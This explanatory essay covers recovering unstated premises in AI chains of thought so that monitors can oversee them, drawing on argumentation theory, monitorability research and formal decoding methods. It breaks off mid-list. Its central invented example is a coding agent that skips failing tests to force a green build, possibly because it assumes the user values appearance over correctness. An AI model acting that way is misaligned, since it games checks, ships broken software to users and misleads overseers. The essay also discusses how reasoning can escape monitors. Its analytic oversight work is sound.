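# Recovering unstated premises in AI chains of thought for oversight

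## What is an unstated premise, and why would an overseer look for one?

An unstated premise is a proposition that an argument depends on but its author leaves out. Logicians and rhetoricians have studied such premises since Aristotle, mostly to judge other people's arguments. Large language models now write out long passages of reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read that reasoning, usually with the help of another model, to catch mistakes and misconduct. Models leave out premises much as people do. If software could supply the missing premises, an overseer might be able to check assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

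### The parts of an argument

In logic, an argument consists of one or more premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example: the weather report predicts heavy rain for the afternoon, so you should take an umbrella to work. The forecast is the premise, the advice is the conclusion, and "so" marks the inference.

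Few people would dispute the advice to take an umbrella, but it doesn't follow from the forecast alone. A listener who drives from one garage to another could accept the forecast and ignore the advice. The speaker assumes that the listener will be outdoors and would rather stay dry. An argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated in this way is called an enthymeme. The word goes back to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*, where it appears to mean an incomplete syllogism. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) recounts Burnyeat's 1994 argument that early commentators may have altered the passage.

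Unstated premises matter because a critic can attack them. The Stanford entry describes a Humane Society co-ordinator who argued that an organiser of dog fights should go to prison because minor penalties would not deter enough. That argument depends on two unstated claims, that penalties ought to deter and that prison deters better. Someone who thinks punishment is for restitution can accept the stated premise and still reject the conclusion.

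Logicians can quickly close any such gap by adding a conditional. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, write *r* for the forecast of rain and *u* for taking the umbrella. *r* alone does not entail *u*, because *r* could be true and *u* false. Adding the conditional *r → u* ("if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella") makes the entailment hold. But this repair works for every argument, good or bad, since one can always add the premise "if these premises, then this conclusion". Pastor and Oostdijk note the old objection that making an argument valid this way does not show whether the reconstruction is faithful or empty.

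In 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced the term "warrant" for something more substantial, the general rule that licenses the step from reasons to claim. In his stock example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Asked how the birthplace supports the claim, they answer that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, stresses that this rule is general and also covers Jane, Sarah and George if they were born there. For the umbrella, a warrant would be something like "people who have to go out in the rain should carry an umbrella", which applies on any wet day, whereas the bare conditional applies only to this forecast and this umbrella.

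Hitchcock also denies that a warrant is a premise, because people reason in accordance with a warrant and not from it. This distinction is important for a theory of argument but less so for oversight, because somebody can check a rule once it is put into words. "Unstated premise" can therefore cover both premises and warrants.

### What a monitor reads

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Models write it mainly because doing so improves their performance. Letting another model read it is a secondary use, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). A monitor is a person or model that reads the trace, the actions or both, and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or investigate. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026),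 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says that typically one frontier agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it plans with.

An overseer has reason to check a model's reasoning as well as its result, because a result can look fine even when the reasoning behind it was flawed. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models and labelled both the final answers and the first false step. In 24 of the solutions, the answer was correct but the reasoning contained a genuine error, so a monitor that looked only at answers would have passed them.

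*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading traces. This position paper, with some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, calls reading traces a "new and fragile opportunity". The opportunity rests on two grounds, necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier systems. Information in a Transformer moves upward through a stack of layers and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Propensity means that models often think aloud even when they don't need to. The paper cites traces in which models about to misbehave wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Developers who reward only the final answer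 put no direct pressure on the model to remove such remarks.

The fragility has several sources. More reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to reward, may let the trace drift away from readable English. Developers may grade the trace itself, for example on brevity or inoffensiveness, and so teach the model to write what graders like. Training the final answers to look good can indirectly have a similar effect on the trace, because largely the same weights produce both. New architectures might reason in internal states without words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated this diagnosis in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

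Some of this is already happening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper.

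Korbak and colleagues also state a limit that would hold even if nothing deteriorated. Some of the reasoning for a hard task must appear in the trace, but the part an overseer would object to may still be missing.

### An invented case: two skipped tests

Suppose that a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software on a user's behalf, is preparing a new version of a program for release. The case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic. The agent writes:

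> The release needs a green build by noon. Only two date-handling tests still fail. I will mark them as skipped.

A build is the automated process that assembles the program and runs its tests, and it shows green when the required checks pass. To mark a test as skipped is to tell the testing tool not to run it. So the agent has given two reasons and drawn a conclusion, in this case a decision. As with the umbrella, the reasons do not suffice. Here are four propositions that might fill the gap:

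- **P0:** If the release needs a green build by noon and only two date-handling tests still fail, then the agent should mark those tests as skipped.
- **P1:** Under the release rules, a skipped test counts as a pass.
- **P2:** The two tests are faulty and the code is right.
- **P3:** The user cares more about the green light than about correct dates.

P0 is this argument's bare conditional, *r → u*. An overseer who receives it learns nothing and can only ask for a better premise.

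P1 is a claim about the release rules, so the overseer can check it by reading them. If P1 is false, the plan won't make the build pass, and a one-line correction to the agent should be enough. If P1 is true, the overseer may want to discuss the rules with whoever wrote them.

To check P2, an engineer has to run the code on dates with known answers, such as the end of February in a leap year, and compare the results with what the tests expect. If the tests are indeed wrong, skipping them for a day does little harm, and the team can repair them after the release. If the code is wrong, the release should wait because customers would get wrong dates.

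P3 is the premise that the user would rather have software that appears to work than software that does. The natural way to check it is to ask the user. It is also the most worrying of the four premises because, unlike a mistake about the release rules, it would presumably affect the agent's other tasks. An overseer who found P3 behind this decision would therefore have reason to review the agent's earlier work as well.

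An agent can also rely on more than one of the candidates. P1 establishes at most that skipping the tests will produce a green build, not that a green build obtained that way is worth having. An agent relying on P1 and P2 is taking a defensible shortcut, while one relying on P1 and P3 is passing off broken software. Both could have written the same three sentences and taken the same action, so a monitor that sees only the trace and the action cannot tell them apart. Choosing among the candidates requires a further criterion, and theorists of argument disagree about what it should be.

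### Why the premise is missing

The simplest explanation is that the premise was too obvious to write down. *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes an encyclopedia definition that refers to propositions "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement". Pastor and Oostdijk connect the omission of such premises with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not be more informative than the occasion requires. If everyone on the team knows that skipped tests count as passes, there is no need to write out P1.

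This is usually innocent, but doubtful premises can go unstated too. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly didn't challenge slogans that only suggested the Left would bring in property taxes or open the borders. When pilot versions made the same claims outright, people found them implausible and objected at once. Readers tend not to examine a premise they have supplied themselves. A monitor could overlook P3 for the same reason, though this evidence concerns human readers and models may differ.

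A premise may also be absent because the model computed it without writing it. A model does a lot of calculation in its activations, the internal numbers from which it produces each piece of text, and none of this appears in the trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites experiments in which models benefited from a "chain of thought" made entirely of meaningless filler. The capacity to compute without writing is growing quickly. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Debugging is not competition mathematics, but an engineer might reach a judgement like P2 in a few minutes, so its absence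 from the trace is weak evidence that the model never made it.

Training can widen this gap. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that when developers reward short reasoning, the model can omit steps that it doesn't need to write down but that a monitor needs to read.

The model may contain nothing that corresponds to the missing premise. Perhaps training rewarded passing builds, skipping tests produced them, and the agent now skips failing tests near a deadline. That habit need not involve any view about release rules, faulty tests or the user's wishes, just as a person can flip a light switch during a power cut without having concluded that the power is on. The trace may also be an afterthought. Schulz distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its result from "CoT-as-rationalization", which is text that the model could have done without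 and may have produced after the fact.

Hitchcock raises a version of this worry about human arguments. He says that analysts who insist on finding the hidden premise may be trying to discover "something that is not there". He draws on a distinction between *needed* assumptions, which one must add for the argument to hold, and *used* assumptions, which the reasoner relied on. The skipped-tests argument needs an assumption whatever went on inside the agent, but that doesn't show that the agent used one.

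Hitchcock advises that when nobody can question the arguer, we should ask whether any available warrant would justify the step. That is good advice for deciding whether to believe a conclusion, but it is not enough for deciding whether to trust an agent. Suppose P2 is true, so skipping the tests was harmless, but the agent acted on P3. Adding P2 repairs the argument, and the release goes well. But next week, when the tests are sound and the code is broken, the agent skips them again. If the agent acted on no premise, telling it the truth about the tests may change nothing, and the developer would do better to remove its permission to skip tests or change its training.

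### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can contain good reasons and still be unfaithful, if those reasons played no part in the decision. Showing this requires evidence beyond the trace's wording.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it is shown. It depends on the behaviour, the monitor's skill, and whether the monitor sees the trace, the actions or both.

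Monitorability and faithfulness do not always go together. Schulz argues that a safety case built on monitoring does not require complete faithfulness, only that the model cannot reason its way to the dangerous act without the monitor catching it. On this view, irrelevant or decorative text elsewhere in the trace does not weaken the safety case. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a broader notion of monitorability, which includes any evidence that helps people tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

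*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures of two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage. As Anwar and colleagues apply them, a trace gets full marks for legibility if an unaided human can understand all of it, and full marks for coverage if it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The skipped-tests trace is perfectly legible but has poor coverage, which supplying P1, P2 or P3 would appear to improve. However, a premise that someone else adds after the agent has finished writing can make the trace more complete without making it more faithful.

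## Which missing premise is the right one to supply?

P0 to P3 are only four of the countless propositions that would help close the gap in the skipped-tests argument. Philosophers in informal logic, the study of everyday argument, call choosing among such candidates the problem of missing premises. Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that this is more than one problem, because an analyst has to decide whether an argument has a gap before deciding what belongs in it. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to add, and it starts with P0.

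### Why the trivial conditional is so hard to beat

If A is the agent's two stated reasons and C is its conclusion, that it should skip the tests, then P0 is the conditional A → C. Any other premise B that repairs the argument must, together with A, entail C. B then entails A → C, because anyone who accepts B and then learns A must accept C. Every successful repair therefore entails P0. As Miller (2019) puts it in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, the conditional is the logically weakest premise that will make the argument valid.

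A proposition can't be more probable than something it entails, so P0 is at least as probable as any other premise that closes the gap. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, used this point against the critical-thinking theorist Robert Ennis, who had advised analysts to attribute the most plausible gap-filler available. A program that followed Ennis's advice would never find a premise more plausible than P0. Burke allows that a general rule sometimes looks more plausible at first than one of its consequences, but this advantage disappears once people notice the entailment.

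P0 is of little use, because deciding whether it is true is the same task as deciding whether the agent's reasons support its plan. It also doesn't really complete the argument. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, which Govier retells, a Tortoise accepts some premises and also accepts that if they are true then Z is true. It still won't accept Z until Achilles writes down one more premise, that if all of those statements are true then Z is true. Achilles writes it down, and the Tortoise asks for another. Reasoners have to use some rule without stating it, or they would never conclude anything. Govier would exclude the conditional as a candidate.

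Some textbooks use a stricter logical test to narrow the choice. Together with the stated reasons, the missing premise must yield the conclusion, and its denial must yield the denial of the conclusion. Neither the premise nor its denial may do this without the stated reasons. P0 fails because its denial alone rules out C. But "the agent should skip the tests if and only if the release needs a green build by noon and only those two tests fail" passes, and it is hardly more helpful. Miller proves that, except in extreme cases, many other premises pass too. His construction even lets an analyst include irrelevant material, such as whether it is raining in Lisbon. Logic can show that a premise is sufficient, but a program that searches for premises formally needs some further criterion for choosing among them.

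### Completing the argument

Deductivists hold that in a good argument the premises entail the conclusion, so they add premises until the entailment holds. This appeals to an overseer because it moves all the doubt from the inference to a list of statements that someone can check one at a time.

The list of missing premises gets long, however. Given P1 and P2, skipped tests count as passes and these two tests are faulty, but it doesn't follow that the agent should skip them. The argument also needs the premises that skipping a faulty test does no harm, that the agent has permission, that there is no better way to get a green build by noon, and that the agent ought to do what the release needs unless there is a reason not to. Govier did the same with a short passage about common sense in Voltaire's time and called the result, which had seven or more extra premises, a "critical and pedagogic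 monster".

Worse, a deductivist could build an equally valid argument from P1 and P3 by adding other premises, and would have no logical ground for preferring either version. If the agent merely jumped to its conclusion, the deductivist also credits it with believing a false premise that would have justified the jump. The supplied premises also tend to be too strong. *Finding enthymemes in real-world texts* notes that when someone argues that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, mechanical completion produces "All birds fly", though the speaker may have meant only that birds generally do.

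The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst agree that the added premise should make the argument valid, but they also want it to be informative. They call the bare conditional the *logical minimum*. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (Gerlofs, 2010) repeats their example of someone who says that Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman. The logical minimum is "if Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy". The speaker's argument already shows that he believes this, so van Eemeren and Grootendorst replace it with the *pragmatic optimum*, "real women are nosy". According to *Logic In The Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (2010), the optimum must also be consistent with whatever else the arguer has said.

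This standard rules out P0. The counterpart of the claim about real women would be something like "agents should skip any tests that block an urgent release", which is certainly informative. P2 and P3 are also informative, and neither conflicts with the agent's three sentences. Consistency would rule out more candidates in a longer trace. For example, if the agent had noted earlier that the user cared most about getting the dates right, P3 would be hard to attribute to it.

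Gerlofs thinks that van Eemeren and Grootendorst discard the logical minimum too quickly, and would keep it, with the general statement as its support. Suppose Tony says that Max can fly because bats can fly, and Bob answers that Max's wings are torn. Bob can accept that bats can fly and still deny that it follows that Max can. In the skipped-tests example, P0 would then be an intermediate step, supported by P1 and either P2 or P3. An overseer could accept P1 and still reject P0, because release rules permit many things an agent shouldn't do. P0 therefore has a modest use as a place to record an objection to the step itself.

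### Generalising the argument

Hitchcock's method in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* is more step-by-step. It starts with the bare conditional and replaces any expression that occurs more than once with a variable. For example, Aristotle argues that Doreius has won a crowned contest because he has won at the Olympics. Replacing "Doreius" with a variable gives the missing premise, "if x has won at the Olympics, x has won a crowned contest". Everybody knew that the prize at the Olympics was a crown.

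The repeated expression in P0 is "the two tests". Replacing it with a variable x gives the rule that if the release needs a green build by noon and only tests x still fail, the agent should skip x. Here x could range over any tests at all, only tests of date handling, or only tests of minor features. Hitchcock admits that the recipe leaves this open. He discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. If x ranges over everything, the arguer seems committed to legalising any activity less dangerous than some legal one, and it is fairer to restrict the rule to recreational drugs. In 1985 he proposed making the rule as general as context and plausibility allow.

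The range of x is probably the most important thing about the rule for an overseer. An agent that would skip a failing security test is a much bigger problem than one that would skip only these two. Plausibility is a bad guide to the range, because the broad version of the rule is less plausible and more dangerous.

The recipe reuses the argument's own words, so it will never produce P2 or P3, which mention faulty tests and the user's priorities. These premises can enter only as limits on the rule. Ennis once told a colleague who was driving them to Detroit airport to turn right because the sign read "Chicago". The advice was good only on that road, for people looking for that motorway. Hitchcock lets the analyst add such facts when both parties know them. With P2 as the limit, the agent skips tests that are faulty, while with P3 it skips tests when it thinks the user won't care. Both rules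 give the same result for today's release, and the overseer doesn't share enough background with the agent to know which limit applies.

### Schemes, and arguments with nothing missing

Walton (2008), in *The three bases for the enthymeme*, looks for missing premises in the participants' commitments, common knowledge, and argumentation schemes, which are the standard patterns of everyday arguments. Walton and Reed (2005), in *Argumentation schemes and enthymemes*, found that deductive tools work for some incomplete arguments, while others are better analyzed with defeasible schemes, whose conclusions hold unless new information overturns them.

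The agent's argument resembles a very common pattern, in which someone has a goal, believes that an action will achieve it, and so decides to act. The trace includes the goal, a green build by noon, but leaves out P1, the claim that skipping the tests will achieve it. Common knowledge also favors P1 if everyone on the team knows the release rules. So P1 is the strongest candidate of the four for the missing premise, but it is the least useful to an overseer deciding whether to trust the agent. P2 and P3 are not part of the basic pattern and come up only when somebody asks whether the action might do harm.

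Pastor and Oostdijk combine schemes with deductive completion. Their annotators, who worked on political tweets, identified a scheme, wrote out its rule as a conditional, and checked that all the premises together entailed the conclusion. The scheme restricts which conditional an annotator may add, and the entailment check shows that no step is missing. This prevents annotators from adding P0 unexamined, but it can't settle a dispute between two annotators who picked different schemes.

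All these methods assume that a premise is missing. Prakken, in *Incomplete Arguments in Legal Discourse*, tested that assumption on a Dutch civil case. Many of the arguments seemed to have an unstated premise, often a statutory rule or a commonsense generalisation, but several others only looked incomplete. For instance, an argument from what a witness said can rest on the argumentation scheme for witness testimony and need no extra premise.

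Hitchcock now goes much further and holds that in general no premise is missing. In samples of arguments from scholarly books and radio phone-ins, he found that fewer than 10% had conclusions that followed logically from their premises. People also argue this way when they are thinking something through alone, with no sense of having left anything out. The usual explanation since Aristotle, that speakers leave out what their audience can supply, doesn't cover these cases. He therefore treats a warrant as a rule of inference and not as a premise.

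Hitchcock's argument relies on human introspection, which may be a poor guide to language models. But it fits a chain of thought fairly well, since a model writes its trace largely for its own use and has no obvious reason to save a reader's time. If Hitchcock is right, an overseer would do better to ask which tests the agent tends to skip, and when, than which of P0 to P3 it omitted.

### Needed assumptions and used assumptions

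Much of this disagreement arises because analysts have different goals. Govier observes that someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is true may choose a different premise from someone who wants to know how the arguer reached it. Ennis distinguished the two kinds of premise in 1982, calling the first needed assumptions and the second used assumptions.

Ennis, quoted by Burke, describes a needed assumption as one required "to make the argument a good one", so identifying it means repairing the argument. The analyst looks for a plausible premise that would support the conclusion without changing the stated reasons or making them unnecessary. Here P1 and P2 are the natural choice, because if both are true, the agent's plan is probably fine.

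Calling a missing premise "needed" is slightly misleading, because several premises can often repair the same argument, so no particular one is indispensable. Ennis and Stephen Norris told readers not to ask for logically necessary assumptions at all. Plumer (1999), in *Necessary Assumptions*, disagrees, noting that standardised tests such as the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, expect candidates to find them.

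Attributing an assumption that an arguer used, consciously or not, is a hypothesis about the arguer, and Ennis says to judge it like any other explanation. The best hypothesis is the assumption that best explains why the speaker said this, given what is known about them and the occasion. It can differ from the premise that best repairs the argument. Burke takes an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which someone infers that a woman is bad-tempered because she has red hair. The premise that red-headed women are bad-tempered is enough for the inference and is safer than the same claim about red-headed people in general, but someone who argues this way more likely believes the general claim. An analyst should therefore supply the narrow premise to repair the argument and the broad one to explain the arguer's reasoning.

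A critic in a debate can usually stop at needed assumptions. If no acceptable premise would rescue the argument, it fails, whatever the speaker had in mind. An overseer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised wants the used ones, and here the trace may simply not contain enough evidence. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty plain:

odds of P3 against P2 after reading = odds before reading × (probability of this trace if the agent used P3 ÷ probability of this trace if it used P2)

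The agent's three sentences fit both premises about equally well, so the ratio in brackets is close to 1. An overseer who thought P2 nineteen times as likely as P3 before reading them should still think so afterwards. A more detailed trace could change that. If the agent had written that one test expects 29 February in a year that has none, P2 would become much more likely. With only the three sentences, the overseer needs evidence from other runs, the agent's answers to questions or the model's internals.

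Burke separates out another group of assumptions, which Scriven's method uncovers. These must be true for the inference to be justified, even if nobody would list them among the premises. The decision to skip the tests depends in this sense on the claim that releasing without them is better than releasing late. An overseer can investigate that claim without any theory of what went on inside the agent, and if it is false, the release should wait.

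### Charity, and what it costs an auditor

The usual advice for choosing among readings of an argument is the principle of charity. Jacquette (1996) says to give an argument "every benefit of the doubt" and to reconstruct it as the most compelling inference its author might have intended. This is sensible in debate, since defeating a weak version of a view shows very little. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, argues that participants in an argument have a moral duty to be charitable, though the degree of charity required depends on the kind of dialogue.

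An audit is a different kind of dialogue, if it is a dialogue at all. A charitable reader of the agent's trace will supply P2, because a conscientious engineer might skip faulty tests under pressure. If the agent was in fact relying on P3, the reader has wrongly excused it. This error would be systematic, because an auditor who always picks the most reasonable premise will never report an unreasonable one when a better one is available, which is nearly always the case.

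Jacquette himself says that charity is justified only if people who leave premises out are usually able to give good arguments and mean to do so. That may well be true of contributors to a philosophy journal. But an auditor is trying to find out whether the model is competent and well-intentioned, and a method that assumes it is both can't help with that.

Govier similarly complains that human critics easily mistake a clear and cogent reconstruction for an accurate one. Critics who apply very strong charity overlook the possibility that other people think in ways that seem odd or wrong to us. In *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation* (2025), Stevens also warns that charitable readings can distort what they were meant to clarify. The philosopher Jonathan Adler was less worried. According to Govier's *A New Approach to Charity*, he held that some arguments would still count as fallacious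 even under a fairly strong principle of charity. That offers little reassurance here, because an agent that relies on P3 need not commit any fallacy and may be reasoning correctly from a bad premise.

A serious objection is that uncharitable reading produces false accusations. Critics who attribute to someone a worse argument than the one they gave commit the straw man fallacy. Pastor and Oostdijk, following Walton and his colleagues, warn that anyone who fills in another person's assumptions runs this risk. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, by Walton and Macagno, offers a nine-step method for deciding whether a critic has committed the fallacy. But such methods compare the accusation with what the speaker said and meant, and an agent that wrote only three short sentences has left very little to compare it with.

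Suppose that agents produce this trace 1,000 times, relying on P2 in 950 cases and on P3 in 50. A monitor that always supplies P2 misses all 50 bad cases, while one that always supplies P3 raises 950 false alarms. Engineers will soon stop reading the second monitor's reports or, if they believe them, may retrain the model to fix a fault it rarely has.

The monitor could instead report both premises. Pastor and Oostdijk kept their annotators' conflicting reconstructions rather than choosing one, and an overseer has even more reason to do so, because the candidates suggest different checks. Suppose an engineer runs the code in all 1,000 cases to check whether the tests are faulty. Of the 950 agents that relied on P2, suppose 900 were right about the tests and 50 were honestly mistaken. Of the 50 that relied on P3, suppose the tests happened to be faulty in 10 cases. That leaves 90 cases in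 which the agent skipped a sound test, and in 40 of these it relied on P3. The proportion of cases involving P3 has risen from 5% to 44%, without anyone having to accuse an agent. The check misses the other 10 agents that relied on P3, because it shows whether the tests were faulty, not which premise the agent used.

Keeping candidates open also has drawbacks, because there are infinitely many of them and a suspicious enough reader can attach a sinister premise to almost any action. A monitor that did so every time would be no more useful than one that always reported P3. A candidate should probably be kept only if it would change what the overseer does and there is a practical way to check it, and P0 meets neither condition.

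Scriven advised students to look for "the important, the debatable, the hazardous, and the hidden". Burke complains that Scriven also wanted the missing premise to be plausible and unobjectionable, and that no premise can meet both demands. Burke is right about a single reconstruction, but a list can include both kinds of premise, with P2 as the one that would clear the agent and P3 as the one that would not.

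## Can formal logic find the missing premise?

An overseer who wants to keep several candidate premises open needs a way to produce them, and one proposal is to calculate them. Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London, has written or co-written much of the work on this. In *Real Arguments are Approximate Arguments* (2007), he started from a common logical definition of an argument: the premises must be consistent, they must entail the claim, and none may be superfluous. Enthymemes don't meet this definition, and decoding one means turning it into an argument that does.

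### Working back from the claim

Decoding is a kind of abduction, in which one reasons from an incomplete argument to something that would complete it. Let Φ be the stated premises and ψ the claim. The program looks for a set of formulas Δ that meets three conditions:

- Φ and Δ together entail ψ.
- Φ and Δ together are consistent.
- Δ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough.

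In the umbrella argument, Φ contains only *r*, the forecast of rain, and ψ is *u*, taking the umbrella. Adding *r → u* meets all three conditions. The consistency condition rules out adding *¬r*, "the report does not predict rain". In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so *r* and *¬r* together would prove both that you should take an umbrella and that you shouldn't.

The conditions still allow Δ = {*u*}, which adds the claim itself to the premises. *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2026) rules this out by requiring the whole argument to be minimal. Once *u* is a premise, the argument no longer needs the forecast, so it isn't minimal. A minimal argument can still be long, so a chain of ten conditionals passes as long as the argument needs every link.

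The method works well when the missing steps are mathematical. Ben-Naim and colleagues decode "it is a square, so its corners add up to 360 degrees" by adding that a square has four 90-degree corners and that four such corners add up to 360 degrees, both of which anyone can check.

The coding agent's decision to skip two failing tests is a harder case. Let *n* be "the release needs a green build by noon", *t* "only two date-handling tests still fail", and *s* "the agent should skip them". P0, the formula *n ∧ t → s* (where ∧ means "and"), is a decoding. P2, the premise that the tests are faulty and the code is right, is not a decoding by itself, because no rule of logic leads from faulty tests to skipping them. If *q* stands for P2, the program has to add both *q* and the conditional *n ∧ t ∧ q → s*. Pastor and Oostdijk's formal definition puts factual premises in one set and the conditionals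 that permit the inference in another. An overseer would also want them separate, because an engineer can test *q* by running the code, while the conditional is a judgement about what agents should do.

The formulas are the same if *q* instead stands for P3, the premise that the user cares more about the green light than about correct dates, so the three conditions can't distinguish P3 from P2.

The existence of a decoding also means little. Ben-Naim and colleagues point out that one always exists if the stated premises neither entail the claim nor rule it out. Such premises leave *¬s* open as well as *s*, so the agent's two reasons can be completed just as easily into an argument against skipping the tests.

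### The store of background knowledge

In practice the program searches a knowledge base of background facts and rules that somebody has prepared, not all possible formulas. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2025), in *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, note that abductive methods assume this knowledge base is sufficiently complete. The program can decode the umbrella argument only if the knowledge base already contains *r → u* or rules that do the same job.

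The store's contents matter as much as its size. Suppose developers fill it with sound engineering practice, including a rule that engineers may skip tests they know to be faulty. The program can then recover P2 but never P3, because nobody entered P3. The developers have made the same mistake as the charitable reader, but in advance and for every trace. The program can recover P3 only if someone thought of it beforehand, and that person could simply have told the monitor to look for it.

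Removing the restriction doesn't help either. Ben-Naim and colleagues prove that if the store contains every formula, their rules for adding or removing premises and strengthening or weakening claims can turn any argument into any other.

A good store will usually yield several decodings, which the program has to rank. Ben-Naim and colleagues (2025) propose six criteria, including consistency, minimality, similarity to the original wording and the right amount of detail. In their example, a speaker says that Bob is often happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and seems to be loved. One decoding adds that researchers are often happy. Another adds that giving and receiving love usually makes people happy. They give each statement a confidence level, and an argument supports its claim only at the level of its least certain premise. The researcher version supports the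 claim at 0.7, the same confidence the speaker expressed, so it counts as a proper argument. The love version fails because it supports the claim at 0.95, which doesn't match the speaker's confidence. Weighting the criteria differently could reverse the ranking, and none of the six measures which reason the speaker had in mind.

Both frameworks also let the program delete premises, and the 2026 one lets it rewrite claims. It includes a derived rule that reverses an argument, so that "he is sneezing, so he has a cold" becomes "he has a cold, so he is sneezing". Such changes may be sensible for tidying up a public debate, but an overseer should be much more careful, because the agent's own words are the evidence and editing them may remove the flaw the overseer needs to see.

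### Using the arguments around it

David and Hunter (2025), in *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, use related arguments to help work out what an argument's author left out. They start from an argument map, in which arrows show which arguments support or attack others. Argument-mining software, which finds arguments in ordinary text, would supply the map.

David and Hunter represent unstated premises in default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule has the form α : β / γ, and it lets a program conclude γ if α holds and nothing shows that β is false. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2024), in *Understanding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, give the standard example: if Tweety is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that Tweety flies and is not a penguin, then Tweety flies. The rule applies without proof that Tweety is not a penguin, but stops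 applying if someone shows that Tweety is one. This avoids the overstrong premise "all birds fly", which deductive completion tends to produce.

Claims, like premises, can be incomplete. In another example from Ben-Naim and colleagues, one person says that cities should ban cars, and another replies that cars are vital for getting around. The reply is an objection, but the two statements are logically compatible until the program adds a default from "cars are vital" to "cities should not ban cars". A decoded argument in this system therefore has four parts: the stated premises, the defaults that lead from them to the claim, the stated claim, and the defaults that lead from the claim to other arguments.

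David and Hunter choose decodings for all the arguments in the map at once, picking exactly one from each argument's list of candidates. A combination loses a point each time the logical relation between two chosen candidates disagrees with the arrow in the map. A MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many weighted constraints as it can, finds the combination with the fewest disagreements.

Context of this kind could help with the skipped tests. A second agent might reply, "Those tests are right about leap years", and the software might label the reply an attack. One candidate decoding is the default *n ∧ t : q / s*, where *q* is again P2. It means that if the release needs a green build by noon, only those two tests fail, and nothing shows that the tests are sound, then the agent should skip them. The reply contradicts *q*, which blocks the rule. A decoding based on P3 doesn't conflict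 with the reply, because a user who cares only about the green light doesn't need the tests to be wrong, so the solver would choose P2.

But that choice would mostly reflect how the second agent, or the labelling software, had understood the first agent. Even if the first agent was acting on P3, a well-meaning colleague would probably have raised the same objection, and the solver would still have chosen P2. The first agent's answer to the objection would be better evidence.

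David and Hunter's experiment measured speed. On randomly generated maps, the solver handled 100 arguments with 50 candidates each in under three seconds, whereas trying every combination timed out at 20 arguments with two candidates each. David and Hunter gave the program the candidates and the relations between them, so the test doesn't show whether it would recover what a real speaker left out. Even in the paper's examples with three arguments, three decodings tie for best.

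### Letting a language model write the premises

Feng and Hunter replace the store with a language model. Their system, which they described in March 2026, has five steps:

1. **Generation.** The language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives the stated premise and the claim. The prompt asks for a "helpful" chain of one, two or three short statements that starts from the premise and finishes with the claim, without repeating it. The prompt also asks for an "unhelpful" chain that finishes with something neutral towards the claim or contrary to it.
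2. **Parsing.** A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, in a notation called abstract meaning representation. The notation ignores tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural.
3. **Translation.** Another program turns the graph into a propositional formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy)), where arg0 marks the one who acts and arg1 marks what the action concerns.
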